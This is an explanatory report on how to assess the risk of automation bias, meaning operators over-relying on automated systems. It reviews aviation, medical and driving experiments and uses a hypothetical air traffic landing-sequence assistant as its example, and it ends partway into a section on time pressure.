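# Assessing the risk of automation bias in human-machine teams

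## What automation bias is and what assessing its risk means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. The system may be an autopilot, a program that reads mammograms or a chatbot, and it need not use artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes the case of the UK Post Office's accounting software, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The software's users had substantial evidence that it was at fault, but still preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were stealing.

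Automation bias matters because organisations often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. A doctor confirms a computer's diagnosis, or an officer approves a target that a program has selected, but this safeguard works only if the doctor or officer would notice an error. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, two diplomatic texts also refer to automation bias: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

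Assessing the risk of automation bias means estimating, before a system goes into use, how likely its operators are to fail to catch its mistakes and what would happen if they did. "Operator" here means anyone who uses, supervises or checks the system.

### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, and both can happen with a spell-checker. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. For example, someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the checker didn't underline it. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the system, such as when someone lets the checker change a client's surname to a dictionary word even though the client's own letter, open on the desk, shows the correct spelling.

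In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five studies, the psychologist Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while participants without one missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times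 on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

The participants were students with nothing at stake, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold in a cockpit or a hospital. The comparison between the groups is more useful. The unaided group's results showed that the six silent events were easy to catch, so the aid made the difference. Professionals make such errors too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

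### What counts as automation bias and what does not

The definition requires that other evidence be available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly contradict it may show automation bias, but if nothing contradicts the instruction, the pilot has received bad information.

Evidence can exist without being available to the person who has to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues propose that evidence counts as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. They exclude evidence that an operator could reach only with unreasonable effort, for instance because of the workload or a bad design. They therefore dispute the common description of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets, as a case of automation bias. Analysts reportedly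 spent only seconds on some of the names. If the analysts had no time to verify them, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse, not automation bias.

Separating errors that an operator neglected to catch from errors that nobody had time to catch makes sense for assigning blame. A risk assessor should still count both, since they do equal harm. It helps to record the time and effort an operator needs to check one output and compare that with the time the job allows.

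Several neighbouring terms overlap with automation bias, and writers often swap them about.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is expected to work. It can go on for months without consequence if the system makes no mistakes, but when the system fails silently, complacency tends to lead to an omission error. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed one model to explain both. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

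Automation bias is over-reliance on a system when the operator could have checked its output against other evidence. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its performance in the situation warrants, and it also covers cases where no check was possible. For example, a traveller with no other evidence may trust a translation program with a language it handles badly.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. Trust is calibrated when it leads an operator to rely on a system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. Miscalibrated trust can be too high or too low. Operators' stated trust in a system can be a poor guide to their risk of automation bias. Participants in Skitka's study estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events on average, when it actually announced 94 percent, yet they still made errors by following it.

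Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a system's output when it is better than one's own judgement. People often show it after seeing a system make a mistake. It belongs in an assessment of automation bias because a poorly designed test will reward it. If every recommendation in the test is wrong, an operator who rejects them all gets a perfect score.

### Weak and strong automation bias

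Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by what the operator does with evidence that contradicts the system. In weak automation bias, which they treat as a form of negligence, the operator does not look at the evidence, although it is available. In strong automation bias, which they treat as misplaced deference to a machine, the operator sees the evidence and follows the system anyway.

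Their example of weak bias is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), who gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. The students made commission errors partly because they consulted less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

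A study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) illustrates strong bias. It had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert dropped an independent judgement and adopted the AI's. The switch improved the answer in 29 of these cases, so counting every switch as bias would have been wrong more than two times in five. In the other 38, about 7 percent of all assisted estimates, the expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The denominator of that 7 percent includes estimates on which the AI was right, so the figure will normally be lower than the wrong-advice acceptance rate, which is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that operators follow.

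Strong bias may not always be bias, because an expert who is unsure and has seen the AI do well before may be sensible to defer to it. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so their 38 cases could include many in which deference was reasonable but turned out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the system can do, not on the operator's self-confidence. They add that a lack of confidence would not excuse a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy but then defers to an AI's high-risk label, knowing that the AI's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's.

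The loan officer is a convincing example of automation bias because the officer knows of a specific reason to doubt the machine. Bias is harder to establish in a pathologist who has no such reason, and a single bad outcome is little evidence of whether anyone's trust in the machine was well calibrated. Whether the person was biased matters less for a risk assessment than for ethics, since the human check failed to catch the wrong answer either way.

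The evidence is mixed on how common strong bias is. Skitka looked for it with written scenarios, in which she told 70 students that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and asked them which engine to shut down. Each student answered 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. With both sources in plain view, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. A second scenario, about a car, gave the same average. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her flight simulations came from weak bias, meaning a failure to check. However, the airplane answers had two peaks, with one group leaning towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

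A later experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. Participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The results may differ because Skitka's students were given reliability figures for both sources, which operators at work seldom have. Without such figures, people may overestimate how reliable the machine is.

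The two forms need different tests because counting accepted errors cannot distinguish them. Both tests use a seeded error, a system error planted deliberately to see whether operators catch it. To detect weak bias, the tester leaves the contrary evidence where it would normally be, perhaps on a second screen, and records whether the operator opens it. To detect strong bias, the tester must confirm that the operator has taken in the evidence, for example by having the operator write down a judgement before the system's answer appears. This second test cannot detect weak bias because it makes operators look at evidence they might otherwise have skipped. The remedies also differ. Moving the evidence next to the recommendation may help an operator who did not look at it, but will probably do little for one who looked and still deferred to the system.

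### Testing the team

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system that pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines teams with AI systems similarly, requiring collaboration and coordination. *What why and when*, a review of military human-machine teams from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), questions the word "team" because it suggests solidarity between members, when the machine may be no more than a complicated instrument. The term is still useful here in a narrower sense, because the outcome depends on what the person and the machine do together, so assessors have to test them together.

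The natural place to assess the risk of automation bias is acceptance testing, which determines whether a system may be bought, certified or put into use. The results about human performance are meaningful only if the participants are representative operators, people with the skills, training and experience of those who will use the system.

A risk assessment for automation bias combines three factors: how often the system is wrong, including when it fails to give an alert it should have given; how often the operator lets those errors through; and how bad the results are when that happens. Much of the information for judging how bad the results could be comes from a hazard analysis, a structured search, before the system is used, for ways it can cause harm.

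A buyer who tests the machine alone learns only how often it is wrong. The usual method is to run it on cases with known answers and count the mistakes, with no operator involved. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues warn organisations against looking only at the technical side. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States has a framework for evaluating human-machine teams that covers the team's abilities, how its members work together and the results.

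Skitka's flight experiment shows how much a test of the machine alone would miss. The automated aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Participants who had it gave 88.67 correct responses on average, against 83.68 for those without it, so a buyer who looked at the overall score would have approved the purchase. But while participants with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, they gave about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on what those twelve events are. In the experiment, a gauge that a participant missed returned to normal by itself after ten seconds, whereas an engine fire would keep burning.

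### An example: the landing-sequence assistant

This report uses one hypothetical example to illustrate hazard analysis, measurement and risk rating, an assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. Aircraft approach an airport from several directions, and the controller must order them for landing with safe gaps between them. The assistant uses radar positions, flight plans, aircraft types and wind to propose an order with a landing time for each aircraft, and alerts the controller when the order needs to change. The controller can accept, alter or reject the proposal, and remains responsible for it.

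The controller also has the radar display, the flight data, the weather reports and the pilots' radio calls, and can usually find evidence there against a bad proposal. Suppose the assistant has the wrong type for one aircraft and places a light aeroplane too close behind a heavy one, whose wake could upset it. A controller who accepts that sequence while the flight data show the correct type makes a commission error. If a pilot reports a fuel shortage by radio and the controller leaves the aircraft at the back of the queue because the assistant gave no alert, the controller makes an omission error.

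## The cognitive biases behind over-reliance

Even a diligent, competent controller can accept a bad landing sequence, because several ordinary habits of thought lead people to rely on a machine more than they should. Most of these habits save time when the machine is right. They arise in different situations and lead to different behavior, so an assessor who knows only that operators "trust the system too much" won't know what to look for.

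### Saving effort and withdrawing attention

Checking a machine's answer takes effort, and people tend to avoid effort when a quicker route seems good enough. Psychologists call such a mental shortcut a heuristic. Accepting the machine's answer is an attractive shortcut because the answer is usually right and arrives before the operator has done any work. In *Automation Bias*, an experiment with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute automation bias errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively seeking information.

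*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, links the shortcut of relying on automation to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people generally minimise mental effort. In one of those studies, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations from versions of an AI system that made them think harder, but they preferred and trusted the less demanding versions.

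An operator can also withdraw attention from the raw data behind the machine's output, such as radar returns, gauges or images. For example, a controller who half-listens to pilots' radio calls because the assistant normally raises the alarm may miss a problem that the assistant does not flag. This differs from using the assistant's answer as a shortcut, as a controller does when accepting a proposed sequence without opening the flight data.

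Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure of automation after a long run of working correctly. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under this narrower definition, a figure for automation bias excludes omission errors, so buyers comparing test results have to check which errors each figure includes.

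### Authority, anchoring and confirmation

Some operators look at the evidence and still let the machine decide because they treat it as an authority. In a study that Romeo and Conti include, Keding and Meissner (2021) had 150 senior executives make decisions about research investments. AI advice improved the decisions, but the executives overestimated its reliability because it seemed objective.

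Operators may defer to a machine's advice even when they don't say they think highly of it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, presented as coming from either an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was presented as coming from an AI, but still relied on it.

Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer to bias later judgements towards it. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to assess a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. One remedy is to have the operator answer first, but this has its own problems. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tried both orders with radiologists and cardiologists. Showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy but also increased the influence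 of wrong answers. When the doctors answered first, they tended either to hold too firmly to their own view or, if the AI had agreed with them, to trust it too much afterwards.

First impressions of a system can act as an anchor too. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw an AI's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. So if one of the first few cases in a test contains a seeded error, operators may be more careful for the rest of the session than they would be at work.

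Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A doctor who reads that an AI has found a fracture may look for signs of a fracture and neglect everything else. Similarly, if the doctor already suspects a fracture, they may take the AI's agreement as proof.

Three of the studies in the review suggest that prior beliefs explain over-reliance better than a general deference to machines does. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants used an algorithm's scores to help decide whether to renew teachers' contracts, and they followed the scores selectively. When the scores were low, they were more inclined to end the contract of a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch-sounding name. Selten and colleagues (2023), who tested 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), who studied mental health diagnoses, also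 found no automation bias and gave more weight to confirmation bias as an explanation.

Romeo and Conti reply that these studies cannot explain why people follow wrong advice despite their stated reluctance, as Gaube's radiologists did. This is only partly convincing, because a radiologist can have a low opinion of an adviser and still agree with the diagnosis. Either way, a test needs some seeded errors that contradict what operators expect and some that match it, because the matching errors may well be the hardest to catch.

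### Treating the machine as a colleague

People often work less hard in a group than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. An operator who shares a task with a machine may likewise leave the watching to it.

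Skitka's flight experiment gives this idea some support. After the flights, she asked the participants with the automated aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations don't establish that off-loading responsibility caused the errors, because someone who had pressed every button the aid named might afterwards describe that as handing over the job.

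The comparison with a colleague also has limits. Duan and colleagues (2024), whose study is also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people tend to carry trust over from one AI system to the next but rarely assume that one person is reliable because another was. People may therefore check a new system less than they should because its predecessor worked well.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

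Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links automation complacency and automation bias through attention, although one can be seen as a failure to watch and the other as a bad decision. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the system together determine how prone an operator is to complacency. A complacency-prone operator who has other work to do pays less attention to the raw data. This has no visible effect while the system is right, but when the system fails, the operator makes an omission or commission error.

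Attention can lapse even when the operator looks in the right place. A controller might open the flight data and read the aircraft type without taking it in, and a log of opened windows would still record this as a check.

The model also has a feedback loop. Each uneventful shift seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so the operator checks a little less on the next one. Noticing a failure restores some of the checking. However, a reliable system seldom fails, and an operator who misses a failure may never learn of it, so little stops the decline. If this is right, a test of operators on their first day with a system will probably underestimate their risk of automation bias a year later.

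*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* shows how learning could reduce an operator's monitoring under automation. It simulates the operator with a connectionist network, made of simple linked units that learn by adjusting the strength of their links. The simulation reproduces the drop in monitoring, as well as the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and periodically handing control back to the operator. This suggests that complacency doesn't require a careless personality, although a model that fits known results may still be wrong about how people produce them.

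### The flight-simulation experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known evidence for automation bias, an experiment that appears to be the first study in Skitka's NASA report. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. The eight flights included 22 waypoints to report, 56 occasions when one gauge entered its red zone and 22 when three gauges did so together.

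Participants with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than those without it. The scoring was lenient to both groups, since any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event.

All but one of the participants with the aid followed at least one of its wrong instructions. These commission errors are weaker evidence than the difference in omission errors because they have no comparison group, since people without the aid could not follow its instructions.

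The published paper's summary emphasises that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. That alarm is justified for the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group gave more correct responses in total over the 100 events.

Participants who said in the questionnaire that the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). Those who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer of both (−0.35 and −0.44). Skitka reverses this last result in the text, writing that the participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Her table supports the more natural conclusion that doubters made fewer errors, perhaps because they checked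 more. Or people who checked more may have given higher estimates because they saw more of the aid's mistakes.

Some of the commission errors may have had little to do with the machine. The aid's wrong instructions were always to take some action, while the instruments generally indicated a different action or none. People who are unsure may prefer acting to doing nothing, regardless of who or what suggests it.

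Skitka tested this with two written scenarios in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about whether there was a problem. In one, 61 students deciding whether to shut down a nuclear reactor leaned towards whichever source called for action. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the other, 69 students deciding whether to stop a car with possible engine trouble showed a similar preference, but only when stopping was safe.

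Nobody knows how much of this carries over from written scenarios to real controls, but testers can easily allow for it by seeding errors in which the system wrongly advises the operator to do nothing.

### When little checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Attention and Complacency* (2000) challenged the assumption behind all these explanations, that the operator should have checked more. An operator with several displays can't watch them all at once and has to sample them, looking at each from time to time. Even optimal sampling will miss some events, so a missed event does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

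In Skitka's study, for example, a gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds if nobody responded. Someone who looked at it every ten seconds would catch every event, while someone who looked every twenty seconds would catch about half. If looking more often caused worse errors on the tracking task, looking every twenty seconds could still be the better strategy.

A similar argument applies to checking recommendations. The time and effort an operator needs to check one output is its verification cost. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when

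*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through and *c* the verification cost, in the same units as the loss. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a ten-second check always finds the error. Finding one error then takes 10,000 seconds of checking, or almost three hours. That would be a waste of time for typing errors in internal memos and a bargain for wrong drug doses that could kill a patient.

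The probability of an error also varies from case to case, so a sensible operator won't check every output equally closely. Alberdi (2009) argues that errors that look like complacency may often result from complex decision-making under uncertainty. On this view, how an operator uses the computer depends on the details of each case, the operator's skills and the computer's design. There is some evidence that people weigh the effort involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose maze-solving experiment Romeo and Conti reviewed, argue that people value easy explanations more when the task is hard.

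In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out the optimal sampling strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied their model to data from earlier experiments. The results don't fully support either side. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. The optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less in that task. But the participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. This improvement also fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, although an operator could become more efficient while looking less often.

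Skitka's data partly answer the objection. If the participants with the aid had been saving attention to use elsewhere, they should have done better at something else, but their tracking was not significantly better than the unaided group's, and they reported just as much effort and difficulty. They also thought the aid was less reliable than it was, which should have made them check more. On the other hand, they responded correctly to more of the events that the aid handled well, and as students with nothing at stake, they had little reason to look for its mistakes. The experiment is good but inconclusive evidence that they checked too little, because it did not establish how much checking would have been optimal.

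An operator may be right to skip a check that almost never finds anything, but an employer who counts on that check still has no safeguard.

### A standard of correct checking

An assessor therefore needs to define correct checking before a test. For each kind of output, the standard should specify which evidence the operator should consult, when and how quickly, and what discrepancy to notice. Tests of the machine show how often it is wrong, the hazard analysis shows what losses an error could cause, and timing representative operators shows how long checking takes. The losses have to include harm to everyone affected, because the operator who saves ten seconds by not checking is often not the person harmed by the error.

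For the landing-sequence assistant, the standard might require the controller to check the aircraft types against the flight data whenever the assistant places a light aircraft behind a heavy one. Checking every pair could take too much attention from the radar. For omission errors, the standard might require the controller to keep listening for fuel shortages and other emergencies on the radio, even if the assistant gives no alert.

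Operators have to be able to meet the standard under the workload of the real job. One way to check this is to have a comparison group work without the system, as in Skitka's experiment. If operators can't meet the standard even when they try, the employer has to change the workload, the display or the system.

With a standard in place, the assessor can interpret an error properly. If an operator made the required check and still missed the error, the evidence may have been unclear or the operator may have deferred to the machine. Skipping the check is a sign of over-reliance even when the recommendation was right. Counting only accepted errors would miss skipped checks on correct recommendations, which are likely to make up most skipped checks when the system is reliable.

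| Bias | What triggers it | Behavior that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | A quick answer from the system and a high verification cost | Accepts the output without opening the evidence |
| Withdrawing attention | Other tasks to do and a long run without failures | Looks at raw data less often and misses events that bring no alert |
| Treating the machine as an authority | Advice that seems objective or shows no uncertainty | Sees contrary evidence and follows the system anyway |
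| Anchoring | Seeing the system's answer before forming a judgement, or a good first impression of the system | Gives answers closer to the system's than when working alone |
| Seeking confirmation | A system output that suggests what to look for, or that matches an existing belief | Looks only for supporting evidence and catches fewer of the errors that fit expectations |
| Sharing out responsibility | A system that seems to have taken over part of the job | Leaves the monitoring to the system and describes it as the system's job |
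| Preferring action | Uncertainty, when acting seems safe or doing nothing seems dangerous | Follows wrong advice to act more often than wrong advice to do nothing |

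## Tasks and conditions in which the risk is highest

The same operator may check a machine carefully in one job and hardly at all in another. Much depends on what else the operator has to do, how often the system fails, how hard its output is to check, how much time there is and how much of the decision the system makes. Researchers have tested some of these conditions in controlled experiments, but there is very little direct evidence for others, particularly time pressure.

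### The average effect of wrong advice

*Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) provides a baseline from several fields, mainly healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives pooled figures from randomised trials that compared people who received wrong automated advice with people who received no advice. Those who received the advice made a wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54.1 percent), compared with 172 of 407 (42.3 percent) for those who did not. The meta-analysis estimated a 26 percent increase in the risk of a wrong decision.

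That 26 percent is a relative increase. In absolute terms, wrong advice raised an already high error rate by about 12 percentage points. The error rate rose in all four sets of figures behind the total, by 8 to 17 points, but the rate without advice ranged from 26 to 70 percent. Many of the cases were evidently hard for people working alone.

Four other studies recorded how often people changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Goddard reports that this happened in 6 to 11 percent of cases. The total number of cases includes those in which the advice was right, as it does in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues.

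In Goddard's experiment, the measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on which cases are counted. She had 26 general practitioners (GPs) write prescriptions for 20 simulated patients each. After each prescription, the GP saw advice from a simulated decision aid, which was wrong 30 percent of the time, and could change the answer. The GPs switched from a correct prescription to a wrong one in 5.2 percent of all 520 cases. But the advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and if all the switches happened in those cases, the rate was about 17 percent. About half of the GPs' first answers were wrong before they saw the advice. If that also held for these 156 cases, the GPs abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

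The aid still did more good than harm, since it led to a better answer in 13.1 percent of cases and raised overall accuracy from 50.4 to 58.3 percent.

An assessor can't simply apply the 26 percent figure to a new system. Very few of the healthcare studies that Goddard reviewed stated how reliable the system was, so they don't show how the effect changes when errors become rarer. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show the differences between tasks, which are what an assessor most needs to know.

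### Several tasks and steady reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best evidence on competing tasks. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

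After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those using one with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

Steady reliability was therefore harmful only when people had something else to do. This is a problem for buyers, who usually give operators an automated monitor to free them for other tasks. The effect appeared within twenty minutes, so an ordinary working shift leaves plenty of time for it to occur.

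The constant group included people whose routine stayed at the low level. Steadiness therefore seems to matter in its own right. An employer shouldn't assume that a mediocre system will keep its operators alert, because they may stop watching a system that has the same weaknesses every day.

The routine in the experiment failed by giving no alert, so the participants' mistakes were omission errors. The results don't show whether people with several tasks also follow more wrong recommendations.

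The pattern is similar in driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of adaptive cruise control, which still requires the driver to pay attention to the road, and highly automated driving, which allows the driver to do something else. With either kind of automation, drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness, meaning a worse grasp of what was happening around them, than people driving manually. Findings on partial automation are more mixed. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, but others did not.

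### Rare errors and the first failure

The operator of a very reliable system may see thousands of correct outputs before the first error. Researchers call the poor response to that error the first-failure effect. Unlike the general effect of low error rates, it happens only once for each operator, because the operator then knows that the system can fail and perhaps also how.

The experiment by Wickens and colleagues covered two kinds of first failure, wrong advice and missing advice. An operator who expects advice may notice its absence and take it as a warning, whereas wrong advice looks just like the correct advice that came before it.

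In two flight-simulation studies, participants flew manually while watching several displays, and researchers measured whether they caught a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which declined further as they gained experience with the system. This supports the idea that the first failure is dangerous because it follows a long run of success.

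Most experiments use decision aids that are wrong far more often than once in a thousand outputs. Goddard set her aid to be wrong 30 percent of the time because an aviation study by Madhavan (2007) suggested that people become more vigilant and the bias disappears when reliability falls below 70 percent. If so, an aid with 30 percent errors is at the edge of the range in which automation bias occurs, and experiments with such aids may underestimate the risk of a system that is wrong only once in a thousand outputs. But the threshold comes from one study, and it is hard to reconcile with the poor monitoring that Parasuraman and colleagues found in a group that included people whose automated routine was constantly unreliable.

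The risk can also be high when the case itself is rare, even if the system makes mistakes fairly often. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Heudel and colleagues found automation bias to be especially pronounced in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases, such as an uncommon disease. An operator who has seldom seen such a case has less to compare the machine's answer with. The machine may also be less accurate on such cases if it learned from few examples.

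Rare cases in which a system often fails are easy to miss in an assessment because they barely affect the overall error rate. Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong on 1 percent of common cases and 40 percent of rare ones, and one case in 200 is rare. Its overall error rate is about 1.2 percent, and an operator who judges it by that figure will trust it far too much on the rare cases.

### Outputs that are costly to check

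*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis and the machine's answer was complex to verify. The bias was less likely in monitoring tasks. These findings challenged the long-prevailing view in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, that over-reliance requires several competing tasks.

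This explains why the same task gave such different results in different experiments. The participants in the flight simulation who only had to monitor could check the automated routine by glancing at the display. A radiologist has to read the whole scan to check a program's reading of it. When checking an output takes as long as producing it, the machine saves time only if its user skips some of the checking.

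The largest effects come from a task of this kind, reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

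Experience helped radiologists when the system's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced became less accurate. They rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

These falls of 37 to 60 points can't be compared directly with the 12 points in Goddard's pooled trials, because Goddard compared wrong advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Their figure therefore combines the harm from a wrong suggestion with the loss of the help that a right one gives. A radiologist working alone would probably have scored somewhere between those two conditions. The results also don't give an error rate for clinical practice, because the radiologists were rating images for a study, using a simulated product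 that made many more errors than a hospital would accept.

Even a qualified reader may offer little protection against a program's errors. Radiologists are good at reading mammograms when they haven't seen a program's answer, but an assessor can't conclude from this that they will catch most of the program's errors once they have seen it.

Lyell and Coiera's conclusion has its own weaknesses. They found large discrepancies in how studies report automation bias, and few studies tested whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The link with verification also comes largely from comparing studies that differed in many other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Such a correlation doesn't establish that the effort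 of checking causes the deference, since outputs that are hard to check also tend to come from problems that are hard to solve.

### Complexity, interruptions and workload

Lyell and Coiera suggest that automation bias grows with cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands at one time. If so, harder tasks and more interruptions should produce more errors. Lyell and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 120 medical students. Their paper, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, reports that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias errors.

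Omission and commission errors were common in every condition. In simple scenarios with interruptions, wrong advice raised omission errors by 24.5 percent and commission errors by 53.5 percent. In complex ones, the increases were 26.7 and 51.7 percent. If anything, the increases were larger in simple scenarios without interruptions, but the differences don't count as an effect.

This result may be consistent with the review, because a task can become more complex without the machine's output becoming harder to check. A prescription with many details may be hard to write, yet the student can check a particular drug warning in the same reference source as before. If the extra complexity didn't make verification harder, Lyell and Coiera's theory would predict little change. Alternatively, most students may have checked so little in the simple scenarios that extra load couldn't reduce their checking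 further. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against treating every busy or complicated job as high-risk.

In Goddard's experiment with GPs, the difficulty of a case, meaning how many people get the answer right, affected how often the GPs changed their prescriptions after seeing advice. Some changes were for the better, and the GPs switched to wrong answers too rarely to support a firm conclusion about bias. Someone who finds a problem hard has good reason to listen to advice, so more switching on hard cases isn't necessarily a fault.

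Findings on workload also conflict because workload can both cause over-reliance, when a busy operator stops checking, and change as a result of automation. Vasta and Biondi note that some studies found a less than ideal mental workload in partially automated driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Workload alone doesn't show whether an operator is working safely, since it may be low because the operator has stopped watching or high because the operator is checking the automation. A workload questionnaire therefore can't replace measuring what operators check.

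### Time pressure

Almost everyone who writes about automation bias lists time pressure as a cause, because an operator with 20 seconds can't carry out a check that takes 40. Heudel and colleagues name time pressure among the conditions in which the bias is particularly pronounced, along with interfaces that encourage people to accept by default.

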